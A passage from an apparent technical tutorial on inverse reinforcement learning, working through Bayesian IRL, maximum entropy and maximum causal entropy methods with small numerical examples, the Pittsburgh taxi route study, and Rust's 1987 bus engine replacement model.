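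Often no w makes every demonstration beat the alternatives by the required margin. The method then minimises the average shortfall, which can give odd results. In the two-state example, suppose a demonstrator goes to the office on some days and stays at home on others. For simplicity, we compare only these two paths and set the loss for choosing the wrong one to 9, the discounted time they spend apart. If d is the weight on the office minus the weight on home, the shortfall is 9 × max(0, 1 − d) on an office day and 9 × max(0, 1 + d) on a home day.

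If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average shortfall is 9 for every d between −1 and 1 and larger outside that range. The penalty on large weights then selects w = 0, which makes every policy optimal. If the demonstrator goes to the office on two days out of three, the best choice for small λ is d = 1. A demonstrator who goes every day gives the same result, so the learned reward does not reflect the days at home. Squaring the shortfalls, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, lowers d to about 1/3, but the planner still chooses the office every day.

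Ziebart, Maas and colleagues write in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that such cases are common, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model omits something that affected the choice. For example, drivers may avoid a road because of potholes that no feature records.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, declined to pick a single reward at the outset. They gave an example in which one action leads at random to any of three states, and an expert keeps taking it. The expert might be after any of the three. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before any evidence, and uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior:

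P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | r) × P(r)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, needs a behavioural model. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes errs:

P(a | s, r) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

The temperature α is the reciprocal of their parameter for confidence in the expert. Q is the ordinary optimal action value, computed as if the expert will make no mistakes from the next step on. Rawat and Rust therefore say the model treats random choices as errors, unlike a soft-optimal policy, whose values account for future randomness.

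In the two-state example with rewards that depend only on the state, the expert's action is better than the alternative by 0.9(r(B) − r(A)) in both states. With α = 1, the probability of the expert's action is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.9(r(B) − r(A))))

For the true reward this is 71%. Suppose that rewards of 0 at home and 1 at the office start out as probable as the reverse. After ten observations of the expert's actions, they are about 8,100 times as probable as the reverse.

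The data cannot distinguish between rewards with the same difference between r(A) and r(B). Rewards of 0 and 1 give every demonstration the same probability as rewards of −3 and −2. If the prior for each state is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first pair starts out about 400 times as probable as the second and remains so after a million demonstrations. The posterior for r(A) + r(B) is identical to the prior. Econometricians had already encountered this problem. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because a proper prior always makes the analysis possible but the data remain uninformative about some quantities.

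Adding a constant to both rewards is harmless, but the prior can also decide between rewards that lead to different choices. Suppose again that the expert goes to the office from all three places. This behaviour is as probable under rewards of 0 at home, 1 at the office and 0.5 at the café as it is under rewards of 0.5 at home, 1 at the office and 0 at the café. If the office closes, the café is the best choice under the first reward and home is the best under the second. Because the demonstrations are equally probable under both, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Only visits to home or the café could change those odds, so an expert's occasional mistakes can provide information about the reward that perfect behaviour doesn't.

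If the prior treats home and the café alike, the posterior shows this uncertainty by placing half of its probability on rewards that favour home and half on rewards that favour the café. A method that returns one reward would not show this split. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme, given an optimal expert's whole policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero in every state. The programme's penalty was therefore equivalent to a belief that most rewards are close to zero, though it had seemed to be a matter of convenience.

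A posterior still doesn't show which of its features came from the data and which from the prior. One way to find out is to vary the prior, as Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) do in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*. They replace the single prior with a class of priors that differ only in the parts that the data cannot update. With this approach, if an exactly optimal expert always chooses the office, the probability that the expert prefers the café to home could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

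### Sampling the rewards

The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It moves through a grid of possible rewards, proposing one small change at a time. It always accepts a more probable reward, while it accepts one that is half as probable only half the time and otherwise stays put. Over a long walk, the fraction of time spent at each reward approaches its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it doesn't need to compute the posterior's normalizing constant. Solving a new MDP at every step would be slow, but a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged or nearly so. PolicyWalk therefore keeps the old policy, checks whether any single action now does better, and updates the policy only if one does.

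A learner that must act can use the average of the sampled rewards. For any fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, so the policy's expected value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected value, although the average may not resemble any reward the expert could plausibly have. In the café example, with a prior that treats home and the café alike, the average reward makes them equally good.

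Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators had either stopped learning before they reached the optimal policy or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward and lost less value. Its advantage may partly reflect the set-up, because the true rewards came from normal distributions and were spread over all the states, whereas Ng and Russell's linear programme favours rewards concentrated in a few. In simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that encoded this relationship did significantly better than one that didn't. A good prior supplies information that the demonstrations lack, but a poorly chosen one can mislead.

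Sampling still takes a lot of computation on large problems, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead. It uses the remaining uncertainty to choose cautious policies and to select the starting state for the next demonstration. For example, if the two-state expert is asked to start at home, the demonstration shows its choice in both states. A new starting state would not help in the café example, because that expert goes to the office from everywhere.

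### Different behaviour with the same counts

Feature matching avoids the choice between rewards, but it leaves a choice between policies. Consider the demonstrator in the two-state example who always starts at home and spends half its days there and half at the office. Its counts are 5.5 for home and 4.5 for the office. At least two other patterns of behaviour have the same counts:

| Behaviour | Time at home | Time at the office | Chance of being at the office after one step |
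|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at the start; stay at home for good or go to the office for good | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1/2 |
| Leave home with probability 1/11 at each step; then stay at the office | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1/11 |
| Leave home with probability 10/11 at each step; always leave the office after one step | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10/11 |

All three earn the same total reward under any weights on the two features, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers them equally, but each leads to a different prediction of where the agent will be next. Inferring a reward from the behaviour doesn't help, because only a constant state reward makes any of these policies optimal, and it makes every other policy optimal too. Ziebart and colleagues observed that feature matching provided no way to choose among such policies or their many mixtures, and proposed choosing by entropy.

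## Maximum entropy over paths, 2008

### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33.

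In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy when the evidence fits many distributions. Any other choice would express more certainty than the evidence supports. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes how he connected thermodynamic entropy with the entropy Claude Shannon had defined for information, and reinterpreted statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference.

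Suppose drivers can get from home to the office by routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and an observer knows only that the average trip takes 10.4 minutes. Many distributions have this average, including these three:

| 10-minute route | 11-minute route | 12-minute route | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.81 |

The last row has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average. The other two rows each give a route zero probability, which the average does not justify.

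Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole paths through an MDP. In the two-state example, the demonstrator who starts at home and spends half its days there and half at the office has feature counts of 5.5 and 4.5. The principle selects an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its next location. This agent matches the feature counts and makes all paths equally likely, so no distribution has higher entropy. Its entropy over the first ten steps is 6.9, compared with 0.7 for an agent that tosses a coin once and keeps to the result.

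The demonstrator tosses only once, so the selected behaviour describes it poorly. Maximising entropy cannot add information missing from the counts, so an observer who cares how often the agent switches places has to add a feature that counts moves.

### Deriving the path distribution

Assume that every action has a certain outcome and that the set of possible paths is finite. Write φ(ζ) for the feature totals along a path ζ, and μ_E for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to choose a probability p(ζ) for each path so as to maximise

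−Σ_ζ p(ζ) log p(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ p(ζ) φ(ζ) = μ_E and Σ_ζ p(ζ) = 1.

Introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint: a vector w with one entry per feature, and a number η for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The Lagrangian is

−Σ_ζ p(ζ) log p(ζ) + w·(Σ_ζ p(ζ) φ(ζ) − μ_E) + η(Σ_ζ p(ζ) − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to p(ζ) to zero gives

−log p(ζ) − 1 + w·φ(ζ) + η = 0

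The terms −1 and η are the same for every path, so they only scale the probabilities. Therefore

p(ζ) = exp(w·φ(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_ζ′ exp(w·φ(ζ′))

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution does as well. ∎

Ziebart and colleagues interpret w·φ(ζ) as the total reward of a path, since it has that form. The original problem had no reward, and the multipliers w served only to make the counts match. Under this interpretation, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The weights therefore measure reward relative to the temperature α. Doubling both a driver's dislike of delay and the temperature leaves the data and w unchanged.

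For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that turned out to be flawed.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Another way to choose w is to assume the exponential form from the start and make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is

L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w)

Differentiating log Z(w) gives the model's own expected counts, so the gradient is

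∇L(w) = μ_E − Σ_ζ p(ζ) φ(ζ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the two match, which is the constraint used in the maximum-entropy method, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same distribution.

The matrix of second derivatives of L is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. Variance is never negative, so L is concave and maximising it is a convex problem. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) contrasts this with the step-by-step behavioural model that Ramachandran and Amir used, for which fitting the reward is not a convex problem.

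Matching the counts also preserves Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee. Their mixtures can assign zero probability to a path the demonstrator took, but the exponential form gives every possible path some probability.

Another argument for the method, noted by Ziebart (2010) in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, is that it minimises the worst-case log-loss of predictions. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution p and incurs a loss of −log p(ζ) when path ζ occurs. If p has the exponential form, the average loss is log Z(w) − w·μ_E for every source of paths with counts μ_E. Any other forecast would have a higher average loss if the paths came from the maximum-entropy distribution itself. This makes the method a cautious choice for a forecaster who knows only the counts, but it is not evidence that drivers choose routes this way.

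### Fitting one weight

Suppose that only the 10-minute and 12-minute routes are open, and drivers choose the faster one 80% of the time. The single feature is the number of minutes. The ratio of the two probabilities gives

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(10w) / exp(12w) = exp(−2w)

so w = −(log 4)/2 = −0.693 per minute. Each extra minute halves a route's probability.

Gradient ascent reaches the same answer without solving for it. Starting from w = 0, each round adds the expert's average minus the model's average to w:

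| Round | Weight | Model's average trip (minutes) | Expert's average minus model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.600 | 10.46 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.663 | 10.42 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.683 | 10.41 | −0.01 |

Now an 11-minute route opens. It is half as likely to be chosen as the 10-minute route, and the 12-minute route is a quarter as likely as the 10-minute route. The predicted shares for the 10-, 11- and 12-minute routes are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

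The fitted weight depends on which alternatives the observer includes. If all three routes had been open from the start, with the same average of 10.4 minutes, the weight would have been −1.06. This larger penalty on time accounts for drivers not using the 11-minute route more.

If every driver took the 10-minute route, no finite weight would fit, because making w more negative always brings the model's average closer to 10. Ziebart and colleagues point to a remedy from earlier work on maximum entropy, which lets the model's counts differ from the observed counts by a set margin because the observed counts are only estimates. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood for each weight, equal to the margin times the weight's absolute value. With a margin of 0.4 minutes, drivers who always take the fastest route also yield a weight of −0.693, so the observer's choice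 of margin determines how rational they appear.

### The backward and forward passes

The gradient requires the model's expected counts, which are a sum over all paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the approach as intractable for long trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths by working through the states, much as value iteration does.

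Suppose the two original routes share a 4-minute road from home to a junction. From there, one road reaches the office in 6 minutes and another in 8. The new 11-minute road goes directly from home to the office. The weight is −0.693, so a road of m minutes contributes a factor of 1/2ᵐ.

The backward pass starts at the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the office, with Z(office) = 1. Each state's sum follows from those of the states after it:

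Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. For the junction, Z = 1/64 + 1/256 = 5/256. For home, Z = 1/16 × 5/256 + 1/2048 = 7/4096. The probability of an action is its share of the sum:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s)

A driver leaving home heads for the junction with probability 5/7 and then takes the 6-minute road with probability 4/5.

The forward pass starts at home with a probability of 1 and sends it along the roads. The junction receives 5/7, the 6-minute road 4/7, the 8-minute road 1/7 and the direct road 2/7, as before. Multiplying each road's probability by its minutes and adding up gives an expected trip of 10.57 minutes. The full algorithm repeats four steps:

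1. Run the backward pass with the current weights.
2. Run the forward pass to find how often the model visits each state.
3. Turn the visits into expected feature counts and subtract them from the expert's counts.
4. Move the weights in the direction of the difference.

Real road networks contain loops, so there are infinitely many paths and Z may be infinite even when every step has a cost. If a driver has three choices at each junction and each step costs 1, there are up to 3ⁿ paths of n steps, each contributing e⁻ⁿ. Since 3 is larger than e, the total can grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues limit paths to a large fixed number of steps in their general algorithm, and note that the best-fitting weights keep Z finite when all the demonstrations reach their destination.

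The algorithm's forward step, as printed in 2008, swaps the two ends of each transition, which a 2010 revision corrects. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many later programs used the approximate versions. Their own algorithm computes the counts exactly for demonstrations of different lengths. It adds an artificial state where shorter paths remain until the longest one ends, which made the calculation about 10 times faster on a 4 × 4 grid and 100 times faster on an 8 × 8 grid.

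### Label bias

Suppose three routes to the office are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The path distribution gives each route a probability of one third. In the backward pass, two routes continue from the junction at the end of the shared road, so the junction's Z is twice what it would be with one. Drivers therefore take the shared road two thirds of the time.

A model that chooses step by step, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, rates each first road by the best route that follows it. The best routes are equally good, so half the drivers take the shared road and then split evenly between its two routes, which makes the shares 50%, 25% and 25%. On the return trip, the three routes begin with different roads, so under the same model each gets a third of the drivers.

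Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira had named this problem "label bias" in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), a paper on labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence. In their example, a program must tell "rib" from "rob", and it commits to one word after reading the "r". Each branch has only one continuation, which receives all of the branch's probability, so reading "i" or "o" next cannot change the result. They solved the problem by assigning probabilities to whole sequences, so that the sequences are compared directly. Ziebart and colleagues describe their path distribution as an extension of this approach to planning.

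Label bias can make a worse route the most likely one. Suppose the two routes through the junction take 10 minutes each and the direct road takes 10.5, with the same weight as before. The step-by-step model predicts that 41% of drivers take the direct road and 29% take each of the faster routes. The path distribution gives 26% for the direct road and 37% for each faster route.

Treating every path as a separate option also has a drawback. If the two routes through the junction differ only in their last 50 metres, many drivers would regard them as the same route. If all three routes are equally good, a forecast of 25% for each of these two and 50% for the other route would then be better than one third each.

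### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the records to a map and divided them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the rest for fitting and the remaining 7,403 for testing.

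The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at an intersection. Each trip had its own destination, but all shared the same weights. The 22 features were the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight or made each kind of turn.

Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The table shows the average share of the trip's distance that the prediction matched, the share of trips where it matched at least 90% of the distance, and the average log probability of the routes taken.

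| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Step-by-step choice, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Step-by-step choice, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's improvements over every other model were statistically significant, but it matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the step-by-step model did. Most of its gain over the fastest-route model came from learning drivers' preferences at all. Its lead over the step-by-step model in log probability is larger, and means that it gave the observed routes nearly three times the probability on average. Part of that lead may arise because Ziebart and colleagues, to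 save time and avoid loops, fitted the maximum-entropy model within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, whereas a step-by-step model also gives some probability to bad ones.

The test measured prediction, and no one knew the drivers' true rewards. The fitted costs were still easy to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by fixing the cost of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, and found that each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 seconds. In their 2009 review, they reported that a version with information on time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 82.6% of the distance, compared with about 62% for models that predicted each turn from the destination.

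The path distribution can also infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination, given the route so far, is proportional to its prior probability times

Z(current position → destination) / Z(start → destination)

The ratio for a destination is low if the route so far is out of the way for someone going there. Suppose the office and a gym are each 10 minutes from home, and a driver has reached a junction that is 6 minutes from the office and 8 from the gym. Counting only the quickest routes and using the weight of −0.693 per minute, the ratio is 2⁴ = 16 for the office and 2² = 4 for the gym. If the two destinations started out equally likely, the office now has a probability of 80%.

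The original algorithm did much worse in a later test by Snoswell and colleagues, who used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto on a network of 292,604 road segments. Their exact method predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much of the distance as either the exact method or a model that always takes the shortest path, and did about as badly as random weights. Each action in this network has only one possible outcome, so random transitions cannot explain the failure. The Pittsburgh study may have avoided the problem because it used a narrower class of paths.

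### One distribution, many rewards

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still introduces the 2008 method as a way to resolve the ambiguity of IRL. That description is true of behaviour, since exactly one of the matching distributions has the highest entropy, but less true of rewards. In a 2007 abstract, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their method removed the ambiguity about reward functions, but also that it would match the expert's performance even when the data could not reveal the exact reward.

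The weights are unique only if no combination of features is constant across the available paths. Suppose c·φ(ζ) has the same value k for every path, for some nonzero vector c. Replacing w with w + c multiplies both exp(w·φ(ζ)) and Z by eᵏ, so no probability changes. If there is no such c, the covariance matrix is positive definite and L has at most one maximum.

Maximum entropy does not always lead to a unique set of reward parameters. Snoswell and colleagues write that it does, but their own Porto features are a counterexample. They sorted each road segment by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and whether it had a toll, and multiplied each category by the segment's length. Every metre of road therefore counts once under lanes and once under tolls, so adding 1 to the weights on all the lane categories and subtracting 1 from both toll categories leaves the reward of every path unchanged.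 Differences between weights in the same group are meaningful, but individual weights are not without a further convention. The fitted weight on toll roads, taken alone, partly reflects the choices of the fitting procedure.

A unique weight may still describe the wrong reward, because the observer chose the features. In the earlier example, drivers take the 10-minute route 80% of the time and the 12-minute route 20%. Suppose the slower route also has a toll. A weight of −0.693 per minute fits the data, and so does a weight of −1.386 on the toll with zero weight on time. Each weight is unique if its feature is the only one in the model. When a toll-free 11-minute route opens, the first model predicts shares of 57%, 29% and 14% for the 10-, 11- and 12-minute routes, while the second predicts 44%, 44% and 11%. If a model includes both features, the weights fitted to the original routes are no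 longer unique, because the minutes minus twice the toll equal 10 on both. This combination equals 11 on the new route, so drivers' choices among all three routes can separate the two explanations.

Adding more features makes the reward more flexible but brings back the ambiguity from potential shaping. If each road in the junction example has its own feature, the reward can assign it any penalty. Penalties equivalent to 4 minutes of driving for the shared road and 6 and 8 for the roads after it fit the drivers' choices. Penalties of 2, 8 and 10 fit equally well, because each route's total stays the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula for a soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1. Every compatible reward is the log probability of the action plus a shaping term, with an arbitrary potential for each state and time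 before the end. These rewards give the same predictions for trips from home to the office, but their predictions for other trips can differ. If a tram opened from home to the junction with a penalty equivalent to 3 minutes of driving, most people going only as far as the junction would take it if the shared road's penalty were 4, but most would drive if it were 2.

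## Maximum causal entropy, 2010, and the economists' earlier model

### A formula that assumed luck

Maximising entropy over whole paths works when each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, the 2008 method multiplied each path's weight, exp(reward), by the probability of the transitions along the path. This made agents appear to like risk.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a fair gamble that pays 0 or 2. The expected reward is 1 either way, so an agent that cares only about expected reward has no reason to favour the gamble. The 2008 formula gives these shares:

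| Path | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | e¹ = 2.72 | 39.3% |
| Gamble and lose | ½ × e⁰ = 0.50 | 7.2% |
| Gamble and win | ½ × e² = 3.69 | 53.4% |

The agent gambles 61% of the time and wins 88% of its gambles, even though the coin is fair. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explained that such a formula treats the agent as choosing the next state. The agent can secure an outcome of probability p by accepting a penalty of −log p. The penalty for securing a win is 0.69, which leaves 1.31 of the prize, still more than the sure reward.

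Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias, and it grows with the stakes. If the sure reward is 5 and the gamble pays 0 or 10, the agent gambles 99% of the time. The bias also distorts recovered rewards. Suppose an agent chooses each option half the time, and an observer knows every payoff except the prize. Fitting the 2008 formula to those choices gives a prize of 1.49 instead of 2.

### Causal entropy

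An agent choosing an action knows the states it has already seen but not the ones to come. Ziebart and colleagues built this into the definition of entropy, using a concept from the theory of communication channels with feedback. The causal entropy of a policy is

H_c = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

In the maximum causal entropy method, each action's probability depends only on what has happened up to that point. With ordinary conditional entropy, it could also depend on future states.

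Suppose the agent in the gambling example tosses its own coin to decide whether to gamble. Its causal entropy is log 2, or 0.69, because causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's own choices. The ordinary conditional entropy is zero, because the outcome (the sure reward, a win or a loss) reveals which action the agent took. The entropy of the whole path is 1.04, since it also counts the gamble's coin, which adds 0.69 half the time. If every action has a certain outcome, path entropy equals causal entropy, so the 2008 derivation still holds.

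### The soft Bellman equation

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts μ_E. Ziebart and colleagues derived the solution for a fixed number of steps without discounting. With discounting, as in Rawat and Rust's version, the problem is to maximise

E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] subject to E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = μ_E

The transition probabilities P stay fixed, so the agent cannot choose its luck. Introducing a vector of multipliers w for the constraint gives

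E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] − w·μ_E

For a given w, the last term is constant. The rest is the total that an agent would earn if its reward were r = w·φ and it also received the entropy of its own choices at every step. Let V(s) be the most that such an agent can earn from state s, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In each state, the agent chooses action probabilities qₐ that sum to 1 and maximise

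Σₐ qₐ Q(s, a) − Σₐ qₐ log qₐ

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η for the sum, gives Q(s, a) − log qₐ − 1 + η = 0. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(Q(s, a)):

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

This is the softmax policy. Taking its logarithm and substituting into the quantity the agent maximises cancels the Q terms and leaves

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) ∎

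This is the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman optimality equation with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the weights at which the counts match also solve the original problem, provided that some policy can achieve the expert's counts and every action has a positive probability.

Multiplying the entropy by a temperature α gives the general form:

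π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), where V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

In the gambling example, the gamble's Q is now the ordinary average of its payoffs, ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. The sure reward also has a Q of 1, so the agent gambles 50% of the time. The 2008 formula gave the gamble a value of 1.43 because it averaged the exponentials of the payoffs and then took the logarithm. This gives a higher result than the ordinary average whenever the possible outcomes have different values.

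Fitting the weights is still a convex problem, and the gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The backward pass now solves the soft Bellman equation, and the forward pass follows the resulting policy through the true transitions. The worst-case guarantee on log-loss carries over to a forecaster who must predict each action from what has happened so far. Ziebart and colleagues note that the older formula lacks this guarantee when outcomes are random.

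They tested the method on simulated data. In one test, three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where attempted moves could fail. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than a model that used the older formula. In another, a simulated mechanic chose which parts of a car to test or repair, trading off the owner's costs, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted these choices better than counting how often each had occurred before, even with a tenth of the data.

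A third test used five noisy recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. Ziebart and colleagues inferred a cost function from the recordings and computed the optimal controller for it. This controller did better than the demonstrations when judged by the true cost. A controller learned by maximum margin planning did badly, because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the imperfect demonstrations. For this type of problem, with quadratic costs, the causal-entropy controller provably does at least as well as the demonstrator on average.

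### The two-state example with a soft-optimal agent

Take the two-state example again, with a reward of 0 at home (A), 1 at the office (B), γ = 0.9 and α = 1. From either state the agent can reach A or B, so the two values differ only by the immediate reward, and V(B) = V(A) + 1. The soft Bellman equation for A is then

V(A) = log( exp(0.9 V(A)) + exp(0.9 V(B)) ) = 0.9 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.9)

This gives V(A) = 10 × log(1 + e^0.9) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. In both states, the Q of the action leading to the office is 0.9 higher, so its probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.711.

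These values are higher than the 9 and 10 of the exactly optimal agent because they include entropy. Starting from A, the soft-optimal agent earns 6.40 in rewards and 6.01 in entropy. It gives up 2.60 of the reward it could have earned in exchange for more varied behaviour. The temperature sets the terms of this exchange:

| Temperature α | Probability of the preferred action | Reward earned from A | V(A), including entropy |
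|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 7.72 | 9.76 |
| 1 | 71% | 6.40 | 12.41 |
| 10 | 52% | 4.70 | 73.92 |

The agent acts almost optimally at low temperatures and almost at random at high ones. As with the path distribution, an observer can infer rewards from choices only relative to the temperature α, and so usually sets α to 1.

Soft value iteration finds the solution in larger problems by applying the equation repeatedly. Kang (2026) gives a short proof that it converges in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Adding Δ to every Q multiplies each exponential by e^Δ, which raises the log-sum-exp by Δ. So if two guesses at Q differ by at most Δ, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most Δ, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γΔ. Repeated updates bring any two guesses together, so there is exactly one solution.

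### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

An economist had used the same equations 23 years earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine and pay for normal maintenance, or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine was expensive, but an old engine cost more to maintain and was more likely to break down and annoy passengers. Rust inferred these costs from Zurcher's decisions, whereas maintenance research usually started with the costs and calculated the best replacement rule.

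Zurcher supplied maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated his model on 104 of them, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. If only mileage mattered, the optimal rule would be to replace every engine once it reached a certain mileage. In the records, however, mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000.

One way to explain the variation is to add random errors to the optimal rule. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the theory assumes that the manager behaves optimally while the statistics assume that he randomly departs from the optimum. Instead, he assumed that Zurcher knew things that the records did not contain. A component might have failed, or a driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly. The workshop might have had no free service bay, or plenty of rebuilt engines in stock. Rust represented these reasons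 by a random amount ε for each action, which Zurcher saw before choosing:

- keeping the engine pays −0.001θx + ε(keep)
- replacing it pays −C + ε(replace)

x is the mileage since the last replacement, in units of 5,000 miles. C is the cost of replacement, and θ sets how quickly monthly costs rise with mileage. The model sets monthly costs for a new engine to zero, since adding a constant to both payoffs would not change any choice. Models of this kind are called random utility models. Daniel McFadden developed them in the 1970s for single decisions, and Rust extended them to a manager who plans ahead.

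He assumed that each ε follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and that Zurcher faces new draws every month. These assumptions lead to the softmax formula for the probability of replacement and to the soft Bellman equation for the values.

Rust estimated the costs with a procedure he called the nested fixed-point algorithm:

1. Estimate from the odometer readings how far buses travel in a month.
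2. Guess C and θ.
3. In an inner loop, solve the soft Bellman equation for these costs, and use the solution to compute the probability of each decision in the records.
4. In an outer loop, adjust C and θ to make the recorded decisions more probable, and return to step 3 until they stop improving.

Maximum causal entropy IRL has the same structure as Rust's method, with an inner loop that runs a backward pass and an outer loop that updates the weights. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals and ran his program on an IBM PC. With all of the roughly 16,000 monthly observations, testing each set of costs took around four minutes.

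### What the bus records showed

Rust's main estimates, with standard errors in brackets, assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9999:

| | Buses from 1979 to 1983 | Buses from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buses | 67 | 37 |
| Replacement cost C | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Cost slope θ | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Actual average replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

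The estimates of C and θ are relative to the scale of ε, which choices alone cannot determine. Rust converted them to dollars by setting C equal to the actual cost of replacing an engine. (For the newer buses, the estimates in the table imply a rise of $3.91, slightly more than the $3.75 Rust gives.)

Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. The dollar estimates suggest that he did so because he believed their running costs rose more than twice as fast. Rust had no data on actual maintenance costs or breakdowns, so he could not check this belief.

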